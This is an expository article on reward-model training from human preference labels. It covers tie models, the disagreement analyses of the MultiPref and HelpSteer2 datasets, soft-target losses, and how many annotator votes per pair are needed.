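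Settling every tie in the three-level labels with a coin flip produces the two-level labels, which adds noise but no information. Liu, Pan and colleagues use this construction to prove that a finer scale of this kind never increases the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter upper bound on the error from limited data, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model will improve.

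The assumption is less innocent than it looks. If everyone mildly prefers A and "slightly better" counts as 0.75, the labels average 0.75 even though 100% of people prefer A. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response. This makes the numbers consistent, but the annotator then has to forecast other people's choices instead of reporting a preference. (Unlike the weight of an ox, the right answer here is itself a fact about the crowd.)

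They designed their experiments so that the assumption holds. They took Skywork's pairs, treated the scores of a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the true preferences, and generated labels on different scales. They then trained much smaller reward models on these labels and averaged the results over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
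| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On held-out Skywork pairs, the differences were half a point or less. These results support the mathematics, but they don't show that human ratings satisfy the assumption.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, giving each tie a target of 0.5. They measured accuracy on Skywork pairs and on RewardBench, as well as how closely the predicted probabilities matched the 27-billion-parameter model's. On that last measure, lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69. The results for Gemma were:

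| Share of ties | Skywork accuracy | RewardBench accuracy | Probability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.6% | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 94.7% | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 95.3% | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 95.2% | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 48.1% | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Ties raised accuracy on Skywork pairs by 1 to 2 points, but the RewardBench results were mixed. Llama's were also mixed, at 76.6% without ties and between 75.5% and 77.5% with some. Ties affected the probabilities much more. Without ties, Gemma ranked 93.6% of the Skywork pairs correctly, but its probabilities were far worse than a constant guess of 50% because it was extremely confident about nearly every pair. A benchmark that counts only correct rankings would not detect this overconfidence.

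### Two models of a tie

Statisticians have two standard ways of extending the Bradley–Terry model to ties. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed the first in 1967. In their account, an annotator whose perceived difference falls below a threshold α can't tell the responses apart and declares a tie. The probabilities are:

- A wins: σ(Δ − α)
- B wins: σ(−Δ − α)
- Tie: the remainder

This is ordinal regression with three ratings and thresholds at α and −α. Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from the requirement that ties should not affect the odds between A and B, which remain e^Δ. The three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

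e^(Δ/2) : e^(−Δ/2) : 2ν

for A, B and a tie, where ν controls how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, build both models into DPO. They set α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time.

| Δ | Rao–Kupper: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
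| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

Davidson's model predicts that ties persist at larger differences than the Rao–Kupper model does. At Δ = 1, A gets 73% of the decided votes under Davidson, as in the plain Bradley–Terry model, and 81% under Rao–Kupper.

In their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, labeling the slightly higher one the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training made translations worse. The two tie-aware versions of DPO matched the quality of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the original language model.

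The model trained only on clear pairs predicted very strong preferences on held-out ties, where the metric rated the two translations almost equal. Its reward differences averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, and most of its predicted preferences were close to 0% or 100%. With the Rao–Kupper version, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. Discarding every near-tie therefore risks producing such extreme predictions. These ties came from an automatic metric, though, so human ties might behave differently.

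Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that a tie model is unnecessarily complicated, because a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people declare ties, α is one more number to tune, and extending the model to five ratings would require more such numbers. Ordinal regression avoids the last two problems, since it handles any number of levels and learns the thresholds. The first objection has some merit, because a target of 0.5 also pulls the scores of tied responses together without a tie model.

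### Should annotators be allowed to declare a tie?

Most of the human datasets discussed so far force annotators to pick a winner. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that this distorts preference strength. They assume that the Rao–Kupper model is correct and that annotators who see a tie choose at random when forced. A model trained with the plain loss then learns the probability that A wins outright plus half the probability of a tie. With α = log 3, it learns a true reward difference of 1 as 0.77 and a true difference of 3 as 2.54. Near zero, differences shrink by about 25%. The order of the responses never changes, so ranking accuracy with unlimited data would be unaffected.

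The size and form of the distortion depend on the tie model. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, the same coin flips would exactly halve every reward difference. Halving the penalty weight β during reinforcement learning would fully compensate for that.

A weaker point in the argument is the assumption that annotators who would have declared a tie flip a coin when forced to choose. In Rao and Kupper's account, these annotators may still have a faint impression that one response is better. If they follow that impression, A wins with probability σ(Δ) overall, and the plain loss recovers the true difference. At Δ = 1, they would pick the better response about 62% of the time instead of 50%.

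Nvidia forced a choice so that annotators would look more closely, which assumes that such impressions exist. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, offers some support. Individual annotators declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Some of them may have used ties to avoid making real decisions. But this result compares different people, so it doesn't show that any of them would have judged better without the tie option.

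HelpSteer2's data suggests that forced choices are partly arbitrary. Among preferences averaging "slightly better", 56% favored the second response, compared with 52% among stronger preferences. A plausible explanation is that some annotators with no real preference picked the response they had read last. If the second response had instead come from better models more often, we would expect it to be favored at least as often among the stronger preferences.

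There is little evidence on human ties in reward-model training. Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human-labeled ties, so they asked language models to find ties in HH-RLHF. One model found 847 and another found 3,553, about 2% of the pairs. People declare ties far more often in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate there of 11.4% across pairs of models. The rate rises to 21.1% for closely matched models, so ties do carry information about how close two models are.

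But draws don't always mean that two models are equally strong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that draws are over a third more likely on very easy or highly objective questions, and that ignoring them when updating models' ratings improves predictions by 1–3%. For example, two models of very different ability can both name the capital of France. That draw is still useful for a reward model, which should give two correct answers similar scores.

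Whether forcing a choice does harm probably depends on how many people judge each pair. With several annotators, arbitrary choices tend to split and average out to roughly a tie, as in the HelpSteer2 pairs that averaged to zero. Nvidia dropped these pairs, but Afsharrad and colleagues seem to have kept them as the tie level, since their training and test sets add up to the full 9,125 pairs. With one annotator per pair, a forced near-tie looks like any other win unless the scale includes a very weak rating, such as Llama 2's bottom level, which still records any slight preference. An ordinal loss could learn from the data how small a reward difference that rating implies.

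## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: why annotators disagree and how reward models respond

Having several people judge each pair averages out arbitrary choices and shows which pairs split annotators, so that researchers can read those pairs and ask why. For years this was almost impossible with public data, because most datasets had one annotator per pair and the others published only a combined label. HelpSteer2, for example, first came out with only mean scores (*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 2025). For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues worked with the creators of HelpSteer2 and of a second dataset, MultiPref, to release the individual judgments. They then studied why annotators disagreed and how reward models score the pairs they disagreed on.

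### Two datasets with every judgment kept

The Allen Institute for AI released MultiPref in 2024. It has 10,461 response pairs built from 5,323 prompts, most of them real requests that people sent to chatbots. Four annotators judged each pair. They could declare a tie or mark one response as "significantly" or "slightly" better. About 26% of the judgments are ties. Annotators also gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

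Two of the four annotators on each comparison were ordinary crowd workers and two were experts, who according to *ResponseRank* held a graduate degree in a field relevant to the prompt. All the annotators spoke fluent English and were recruited through Prolific, a site for online studies. Zhang and colleagues count 189 annotators, while *RE-PO* (2025) counts 227 in the official training data. By either count, annotators judged an average of around 200 pairs each.

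HelpSteer2's annotators, about 1,000 people in the United States, scored each response separately. To get preferences, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each annotator's helpfulness score for one response from their score for the other. They treated a difference of 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. They used all of the roughly 12,000 pairs, including those Nvidia had filtered out because annotators disagreed too much.

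### Which pairs count as diverging

A pair has diverging preferences if annotators prefer opposite responses and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. For example, a pair counts if one annotator finds A significantly better, two declare a tie and the fourth finds B slightly better. It doesn't count if two annotators slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B, because all four may see a near-tie.

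By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Dropping the condition about strength raises the MultiPref share to 45.6%, according to a recount in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Pairs on which annotators significantly prefer opposite responses are less common, at about 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.11%, but the recount finds polarized judgments on 11.4% of pairs, so this is almost certainly a slip.)

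Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both values are low and measure agreement before any filtering, unlike the figures near 0.9 that Nvidia reported for its final datasets.

The gap between 39% and 24% is hard to interpret because the share of diverging pairs depends on how many people judge each one. If every annotator independently picked the more popular response 86% of the time, 36% of pairs would contain at least one opposing vote with three annotators, and 45% would with four. HelpSteer2 has between three and five annotators per pair, and subtracting scores creates extra ties. Kappa compares annotators two at a time, so the number of annotators affects it less, but the datasets' different scales still complicate the comparison.

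### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes of disagreement by reading 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the list consistently. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
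|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
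| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt in HelpSteer2 is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes itself as a robust, scalable database server, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are sensible readings of the request, but a user who wanted one would have little use for the other.

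Differences in style are the most common cause of disagreement between annotators. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Researchers had already noticed that annotators favor longer responses on average. Zhang and colleagues add that individual annotators often disagree about how much detail they want, which can't be seen from the average.

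In one example of a refusal, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refuses while the other engages enthusiastically. Safety refusals appear only in the MultiPref sample, probably because some of its prompts come from a set that Anthropic collected to test harmlessness.

In the example of an error, a HelpSteer2 user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response recommends Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither answers the question. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics would have to judge by presentation, while an expert would have to choose between two wrong answers.

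### How much of the disagreement is error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. They say that more than 75% of disagreements are influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity and how annotators interpret unclear prompts. Their conclusion is plausible, but the coding of disagreements supports it less strongly than the 75% figure suggests.

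The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The list has no category for mistakes by annotators, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button. Coders would have had to assign any careless vote to some other cause, and most pairs differ enough in length or format for that to be given as the cause. The figures of 14% and 24% therefore do not estimate how often annotators make mistakes.

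The study also has no comparison group, since the coders read only diverging pairs. If 40% of the pairs that annotators agree on also differ noticeably in length, the same difference in 38% or 44% of diverging pairs is little evidence of what caused the disagreement. The study could have addressed this by having the coders read a mixture of agreed and diverging pairs without knowing which were which.

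The coders agreed moderately well. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated here with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as the minimum alpha for even tentative conclusions.

The samples are also small. Zhang and colleagues do not state which sample the percentages come from, but nearly all are even numbers, as they would be for 50 pairs. With 50 pairs, a figure of 24% has a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%.

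The high share of diverging pairs isn't evidence against error either, because one opposing vote out of four is enough to make a pair diverge, provided at least one annotator's preference is significant. In the earlier example, each annotator missed the popular answer only 14% of the time, yet 45% of pairs contained opposing votes. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a set of strongly divided items by requiring at least two people to dissent from the majority, because a single dissenter is more likely to have been careless.

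Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, separated MultiPref's experts from its crowd workers. The two experts on a pair give different verdicts 50.1% of the time, a figure that apparently counts a tie against a win as a disagreement. Screening annotators for expertise therefore doesn't produce consensus. The experts' majority verdict also differs from the crowd workers' on 48% to 51% of pairs, whether the two models that wrote the responses are close in quality or far apart. This suggests that near-ties probably aren't the main cause of disagreement, although a strong and a weak model can still write equally good answers to an easy prompt.

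Jha also looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners. A similar comparison on another dataset, MT-Bench, gave 8.5%. Experts and crowd workers may value different things, but chance could also explain the result. If annotators were effectively choosing at random on 18% of the 2,885 pairs, and the two groups agreed on all the rest, they would choose opposite winners on 9%. Comparing two random pairs of annotators from the same pool would show how much of the difference comes from expertise.

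The HelpSteer2 ratings offer some evidence that taste is not the main cause of disagreement. If it were, people should disagree much less about whether a response is correct than about whether it is helpful. But *Diffusion Reward Models* finds that annotators' ratings of a response differ by at least 2 points almost as often for correctness (42.0%) as for helpfulness (43.5%). This may be because annotators who like a response also rate it as more correct. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people's ratings of correctness almost perfectly match their ratings of overall quality.

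Individual annotators are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of similar prompts in two other datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs in PRISM and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be justified because the prompts were not identical, but stable preferences should produce more consistent scores than these.

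Some researchers treat disagreement as noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is, with an average of 0.646 for MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2. It describes the HelpSteer2 annotators as a small group, which seems inconsistent with the dataset's 1,000 annotators, so the second figure may not describe individuals. *RE-PO* learns a similar reliability for each MultiPref annotator during DPO training, and its language models score higher on AlpacaEval 2 than those trained with plain DPO. Such methods assume that each pair has a right answer, so an annotator with unusual but consistent preferences looks unreliable, just as a careless one does. Better AlpacaEval scores don't distinguish the two either, because the benchmark's automatic judge also favors some kinds of responses over others.

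Evidence is missing on whether annotators would make the same choices if they judged the pairs they disagreed on again. Annotators with settled tastes would mostly repeat their choices, while careless annotators often would not.

### Divided pairs get reward differences as large as agreed ones

A reward model that reflected its annotators' judgments would give two responses fairly similar scores when the annotators disagreed about which was better, whatever the cause of the disagreement. To test whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset. One version used a single majority label per pair. Another used every annotator's judgment as a separate training example, so a pair with a three-to-one split appeared three times with one winner and once with the other.

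They then sorted about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset by agreement. In an agreed preference, nobody preferred the response that the majority rejected. In an agreed tie, most annotators declared a tie. The table shows the average predicted preference σ(Δ) for whichever response the reward model scored higher, so the lowest possible value is 50%.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority label | MultiPref, all judgments | HelpSteer2, majority label | HelpSteer2, all judgments |
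|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, significant on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the reward model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones. Its average prediction corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4 for diverging pairs and 1.3 for agreed ones. It was most confident about the pairs on which annotators disagreed most sharply. A language model trained on these rewards would therefore learn to favor one response as strongly where annotators disagree as where they agree.

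HelpSteer2 shows a weaker version of the pattern, with diverging pairs 3 or 4 points below agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained regression models on HelpSteer2. The version trained on combined scores put the two responses 0.81 points apart in agreed preferences, 0.71 in diverging pairs and 0.83 in pairs with significant preferences on both sides. For agreed ties, the gap was only 0.41. The reward models can therefore recognize many ties, and their main failure is in distinguishing split votes from clear wins.

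### Detecting divided pairs from the reward difference

If reward models gave divided pairs smaller reward differences, a developer could find those pairs without extra annotators by looking for a small gap between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller reward difference than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. AUROC doesn't require a cutoff for what counts as "small", and rescaling all the rewards doesn't change it.

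The divided pairs in this test were those on which annotators' preferences diverged significantly. The table also shows how often each reward model ranked the two responses in the same order as an individual annotator.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
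| Bradley–Terry, all judgments | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined scores | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all scores | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron (70 billion parameters) | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |

No model did better than chance at giving sharply divided pairs smaller reward differences than other pairs. Most scores were too close to 0.5 to be clearly worse than chance either, since each dataset had only about 70 sharply divided test pairs and the standard error is around 0.04. Nvidia's Nemotron was clearly worse, giving the divided pair the larger difference about 60% of the time. This may be partly because of how the test treats ties. If the other pairs include agreed ties, a model loses points for correctly giving them small differences. Even so, a developer who used small differences to find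 contested pairs would collect many ties and few real disagreements.

Training the MultiPref model on every judgment seems to have removed its overall overconfidence without teaching it which pairs are contested. When trained on majority labels, the model had an average confidence of 76.2% over all test pairs but matched individual annotators only 66.3% of the time. When trained on all judgments, it had an average confidence of 64.7% and an accuracy of 64.8%. A prediction of 66% is not unreasonable for a pair that splits three to one. The clearer failure is on agreed preferences, where the model was still only 67% confident even though nobody voted for the losing response.

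Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found that Bradley–Terry models trained on vote shares give smaller reward differences than models trained on majority labels. They conclude that such models represent disagreement by shrinking the difference. This need not contradict the results above, because they report the finding for all pairs together. In Zhang and colleagues' MultiPref results, switching to all judgments roughly halved the typical reward difference in every row of the table, including agreed preferences. This makes the language model more cautious everywhere without making it more even-handed on the pairs that divide people.

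### How shared surface features can produce this result

A reward model has to score a new pair from features the pair shares with others in the training data, such as length, headings, lists or an opening apology. Annotators also seem to disagree most often about these features.

Suppose that 70% of annotators like detail and 30% like brevity, and that the two responses in each pair differ only in length. The length gap is twice as large in half of the pairs as in the other half, but the vote is 70–30 in both halves. If the model's score rises in proportion to length, the plain loss is lowest when the model predicts a 63% preference for the longer response at the small gap and 74% at the large one. People on both sides are likely to feel most strongly about the pairs with the large gap, so the most divisive pairs get the largest reward differences, as they did on MultiPref.

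If two responses differ only in one false statement, annotators who notice it will all pick the same winner, but a reward model may give the responses similar scores because the texts are so alike.

Real reward models can learn more complicated patterns than a straight line, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides some support for it, reporting that reward models tended to rely on irrelevant cues, such as text format, when the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences. This makes sense if opposing votes about content cancel out while a small, consistent preference for a certain format remains. However, the observation comes from early experiments, and the report gives no figures for it. The developers wrote down in advance what each preference was about, which helped to avoid the problem by letting them keep conflicting preferences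 apart.

### Language models as judges

Language models that label preferences in place of people behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues gave the test pairs to a language model with Arena-Hard's judging instructions, which allow ties. On MultiPref, the model picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs, 73.1% of agreed preferences and 42.6% of agreed ties. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3%, 64.6% and 51.9%.

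The judge also had consistent preferences. When annotators disagreed over a response that complied and one that refused, it chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For unclear prompts, it scored responses that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and those that asked the user what they meant 6.94. Labels from such a judge would hide the disagreement over how a model should respond.

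Jha tested three recent open models as judges and found that all three agreed with MultiPref's crowd workers more often than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The gap was smallest for the most consistent judge. Jha has no confirmed explanation, but suggests that the models may have learned from preference data that came mostly from crowd workers.

Ni and colleagues tested how well language models predict disagreement, instead of picking a winner. They asked models to estimate what share of annotators would give a particular label, using HelpSteer2 and four datasets on hate speech and emotions. On strongly divided items, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers came closer to the human split than ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons. They suggest that training on problems with a single right answer may make models overlook other views. For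 HelpSteer2, showing the model five examples of human labels made its estimates worse in every setting they tried.

The text of a response carries some information about whether people will disagree about it. *Diffusion Reward Models* uses a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. The predicted helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of responses that annotators rated both very low and very high, compared with 37.6% of responses they rated similarly. Single-score models can represent likely disagreement only through the size of Δ, which also represents how much better one response is than the other.

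## Training on all the votes instead of one winner

A developer who has several judgments of a pair can train on the share of annotators who preferred each response. If a share p preferred response A, and Δ is A's score minus B's, the soft-target loss is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

This loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals p, as is the plain loss averaged over many similar pairs. If 60% of the votes favor one response, its score should be about 0.41 higher than the other's. The soft targets here come directly from people's votes, while those in earlier sections came from strength ratings or other reward models.

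### What different labels do with a split vote

A majority label turns any share above 50% into a target of 1, so the loss keeps falling as Δ grows. Label smoothing lowers that target by the same amount for every pair, to make the model less confident. For example, spreading 20% of the label evenly over both responses gives a target of 0.9. The table shows the reward difference that minimizes each loss on a single pair.

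| Annotators who prefer A | Majority label | Label smoothing | Soft target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Keeps growing | 2.20 | Keeps growing |
| 75% | Keeps growing | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 60% | Keeps growing | 2.20 | 0.41 |

Majority labels also exaggerate the strength of preferences when the data contains many similar pairs. If 70% of people prefer A, a majority of three votes favors A 78% of the time, so the scores end up 1.29 apart instead of 0.85. One randomly chosen vote per pair would have given the correct difference. Taking a majority makes each label more likely to match the popular choice, but the labels together then overstate that choice's share of the votes.

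Another option is to enter the pair once per annotator. Three copies labeled "A chosen" and one labeled "B chosen" together give exactly four times the soft-target loss at p = 0.75. The two methods are therefore equivalent in expectation when every vote counts equally and every pair has the same number of votes. In HelpSteer2, where the number of annotators varies, repetition would give more weight to pairs with more annotators. Zhang and colleagues' "all judgments" models used repetition, so soft targets alone would probably not have helped those models detect contested pairs.

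### Do soft targets help?

The clearest evidence comes from classification tasks. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared training on soft labels with training on majority labels for sentence pairs, politeness ratings and ambiguous photos. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence between the predictions and the annotators' distribution by 32% on average. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on the sentence pairs and barely changed on the other two datasets.

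Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested whether label smoothing could match the benefit of soft labels without the extra annotation. The experiments used ChaosNLI, in which 100 annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli measured how well each model's uncertainty tracked human disagreement from item to item. The correlation was 0.64 with soft labels and between 0.45 and 0.49 with five strengths of smoothing, no better than with majority labels. The strongest smoothing matched the human distribution slightly better than soft labels did on the most ambiguous third of items, but its error on the clearest third was more than twice that of soft labels.

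Results on preference pairs are less consistent. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on both kinds of label. Soft targets gave higher RewardBench accuracy in four of six comparisons, with differences ranging from 4.3 points better to 13.9 points worse. On PPE-P, a public test of human preferences, soft targets gave a lower Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) in five of the six, although one of those differences was negligible. Soft targets reduced overconfidence, but the probabilities were still not very informative. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.276, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

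### How little four votes reveal

Soft targets treat the observed share as if it were the true one, and with four votes it often isn't. If annotators vote independently, these are the chances of each result:

| Votes for A and B | True split 75–25 | True split 70–30 | True split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 31.6% | 24.0% | 6.3% |
| 3–1 | 42.2% | 41.2% | 25.0% |
| 2–2 | 21.1% | 26.5% | 37.5% |
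| 1–3 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 25.0% |
| 0–4 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.3% |

With four votes, a pair whose true split is 75–25 looks unanimous about 32% of the time, and one whose true split is 70–30 looks tied about 26% of the time. The standard error of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of votes. For a 75–25 pair, the standard error is 22 percentage points with four votes, and reducing it to 5 points would take 75 votes.

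These errors tend to cancel out across similar pairs, because the observed share is right on average. They do more harm when a pair is unlike anything else in the data. If all four annotators agree on such a pair, the target is 1 and the reward difference can grow without limit. Adding half an imaginary vote to each side would lower the target to 0.9. Kohli tested a similar correction with 10 annotators per item. The correction brought the KL divergence almost to the level reached with 100 annotators, but didn't clearly improve the model's ability to identify the ambiguous items.

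Sampling error also affects tests. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that predicts every true share p exactly will still appear to have a mean squared error equal to the average of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of votes per pair. For 75–25 pairs with four votes, this is 0.047. Zhang and colleagues used only a handful of votes to decide which pairs were contested, so they must have labeled some contested pairs as agreed, and even a perfect detector of true disagreement would score less than 1 on their test.

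### More votes per pair or more pairs?

The number of annotators a developer needs depends on what the model is for. On ChaosNLI, training on the full distribution of 100 annotators' labels improves on training on majority labels. Kohli trained models on labels from random subsets of those annotators and measured how much of that improvement each subset achieved.

| Annotators per item | Match to the human distribution | Identifying ambiguous items |
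|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The match depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Ranking items by ambiguity also requires good estimates of the smaller shares. Preference pairs without ties have only two answers, so their numbers may differ. But Kohli found the same pattern in a two-answer dataset on chatbot safety, where using three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in match and 62% of the improvement in ranking.

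These experiments kept the items fixed, so they don't show whether a developer with a limited budget should buy more votes per pair or label more pairs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared the two options using 50,000 votes for each. They trained language models to judge responses by stating a probability, such as a 70% chance that people would prefer response B. One version learned from 5,000 prompts with 10 votes each, using supervised training to reproduce the average vote as text. The other learned from 50,000 prompts with one vote each, using reinforcement learning.

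A model can learn to report a probability from a single vote per comparison, with the right reward. The best-performing reward was 1 − (q − y)², where q is the stated probability that B is better and y is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 60% of people prefer B. A model that always reports 100% gets an average reward of 0.60, while one that reports 60% gets 0.76, the highest average possible.

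The version with more prompts did better. The table shows the mean squared distance from the vote share and how often the judge agreed with the majority, for two base models.

| Training data | Gemma error | Gemma agreement | Qwen error | Qwen agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 prompts, 10 votes each | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 82.6% |
| 50,000 prompts, 1 vote each | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 85.8% |

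Li and colleagues credit the greater variety of prompts. This is plausible, since ten votes on one pair all concern the same text, while ten pairs give the model ten different comparisons. But the training method changed along with the data. The reward in reinforcement learning directly penalizes a wrong number by how far off it is, and supervised training on text does not. Training on single votes with the supervised method, or on averaged votes with reinforcement learning, would have separated the two explanations.

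The votes also came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played randomly chosen personas. Real annotators may vary more, or in different ways. Li and colleagues did test the judges on 1,000 human-labeled pairs. The Gemma version trained on single votes agreed with the human majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. That test used only the majority verdict of three annotators, so it doesn't show whether the judges' stated probabilities matched human disagreement.

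Temperature scaling, which takes less compute than training, also did surprisingly well. It divides a model's raw scores by one constant fitted on separate data. It gave the untuned Gemma judge an error of 0.084, lower than that of the version trained on averaged votes, although the scaled judge agreed with the majority less often.

### What a vote share leaves out

Even a perfectly measured 50–50 vote can mean either general indifference or a lasting split, and a single-score model gives Δ = 0 for both. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no method can distinguish such cases from anonymous forced choices alone, because the data look exactly the same. They show what two additional kinds of question would reveal:

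| Cause of a 50–50 vote | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees | Annotators abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice separates lasting disagreement from wavering. The proof measures lasting disagreement as twice the gap between the first two columns. Letting people abstain or declare a tie identifies indifference. A developer needs both repeated questions and a tie or abstain option to distinguish all three cases.

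When a question is repeated, people may remember their first answer and stick to it, which would make a wavering preference look settled. The number of votes needed is a bigger problem. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 512 ordinary votes per pair in addition to the extra questions, while MultiPref has four votes per pair. A developer would therefore have to pool answers across similar pairs, such as all those in which one response refuses.

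Training several reward models doesn't avoid the problem if they learn only from vote shares. Halpern and colleagues build an ensemble in which the share of models preferring A should match the share of annotators preferring A. Each new model trains on the error left by the earlier ones. They want each model to represent a coherent point of view, so that a developer can train a separate language model on each. But if everyone is indifferent and votes at random, the ensemble will still split into two camps.

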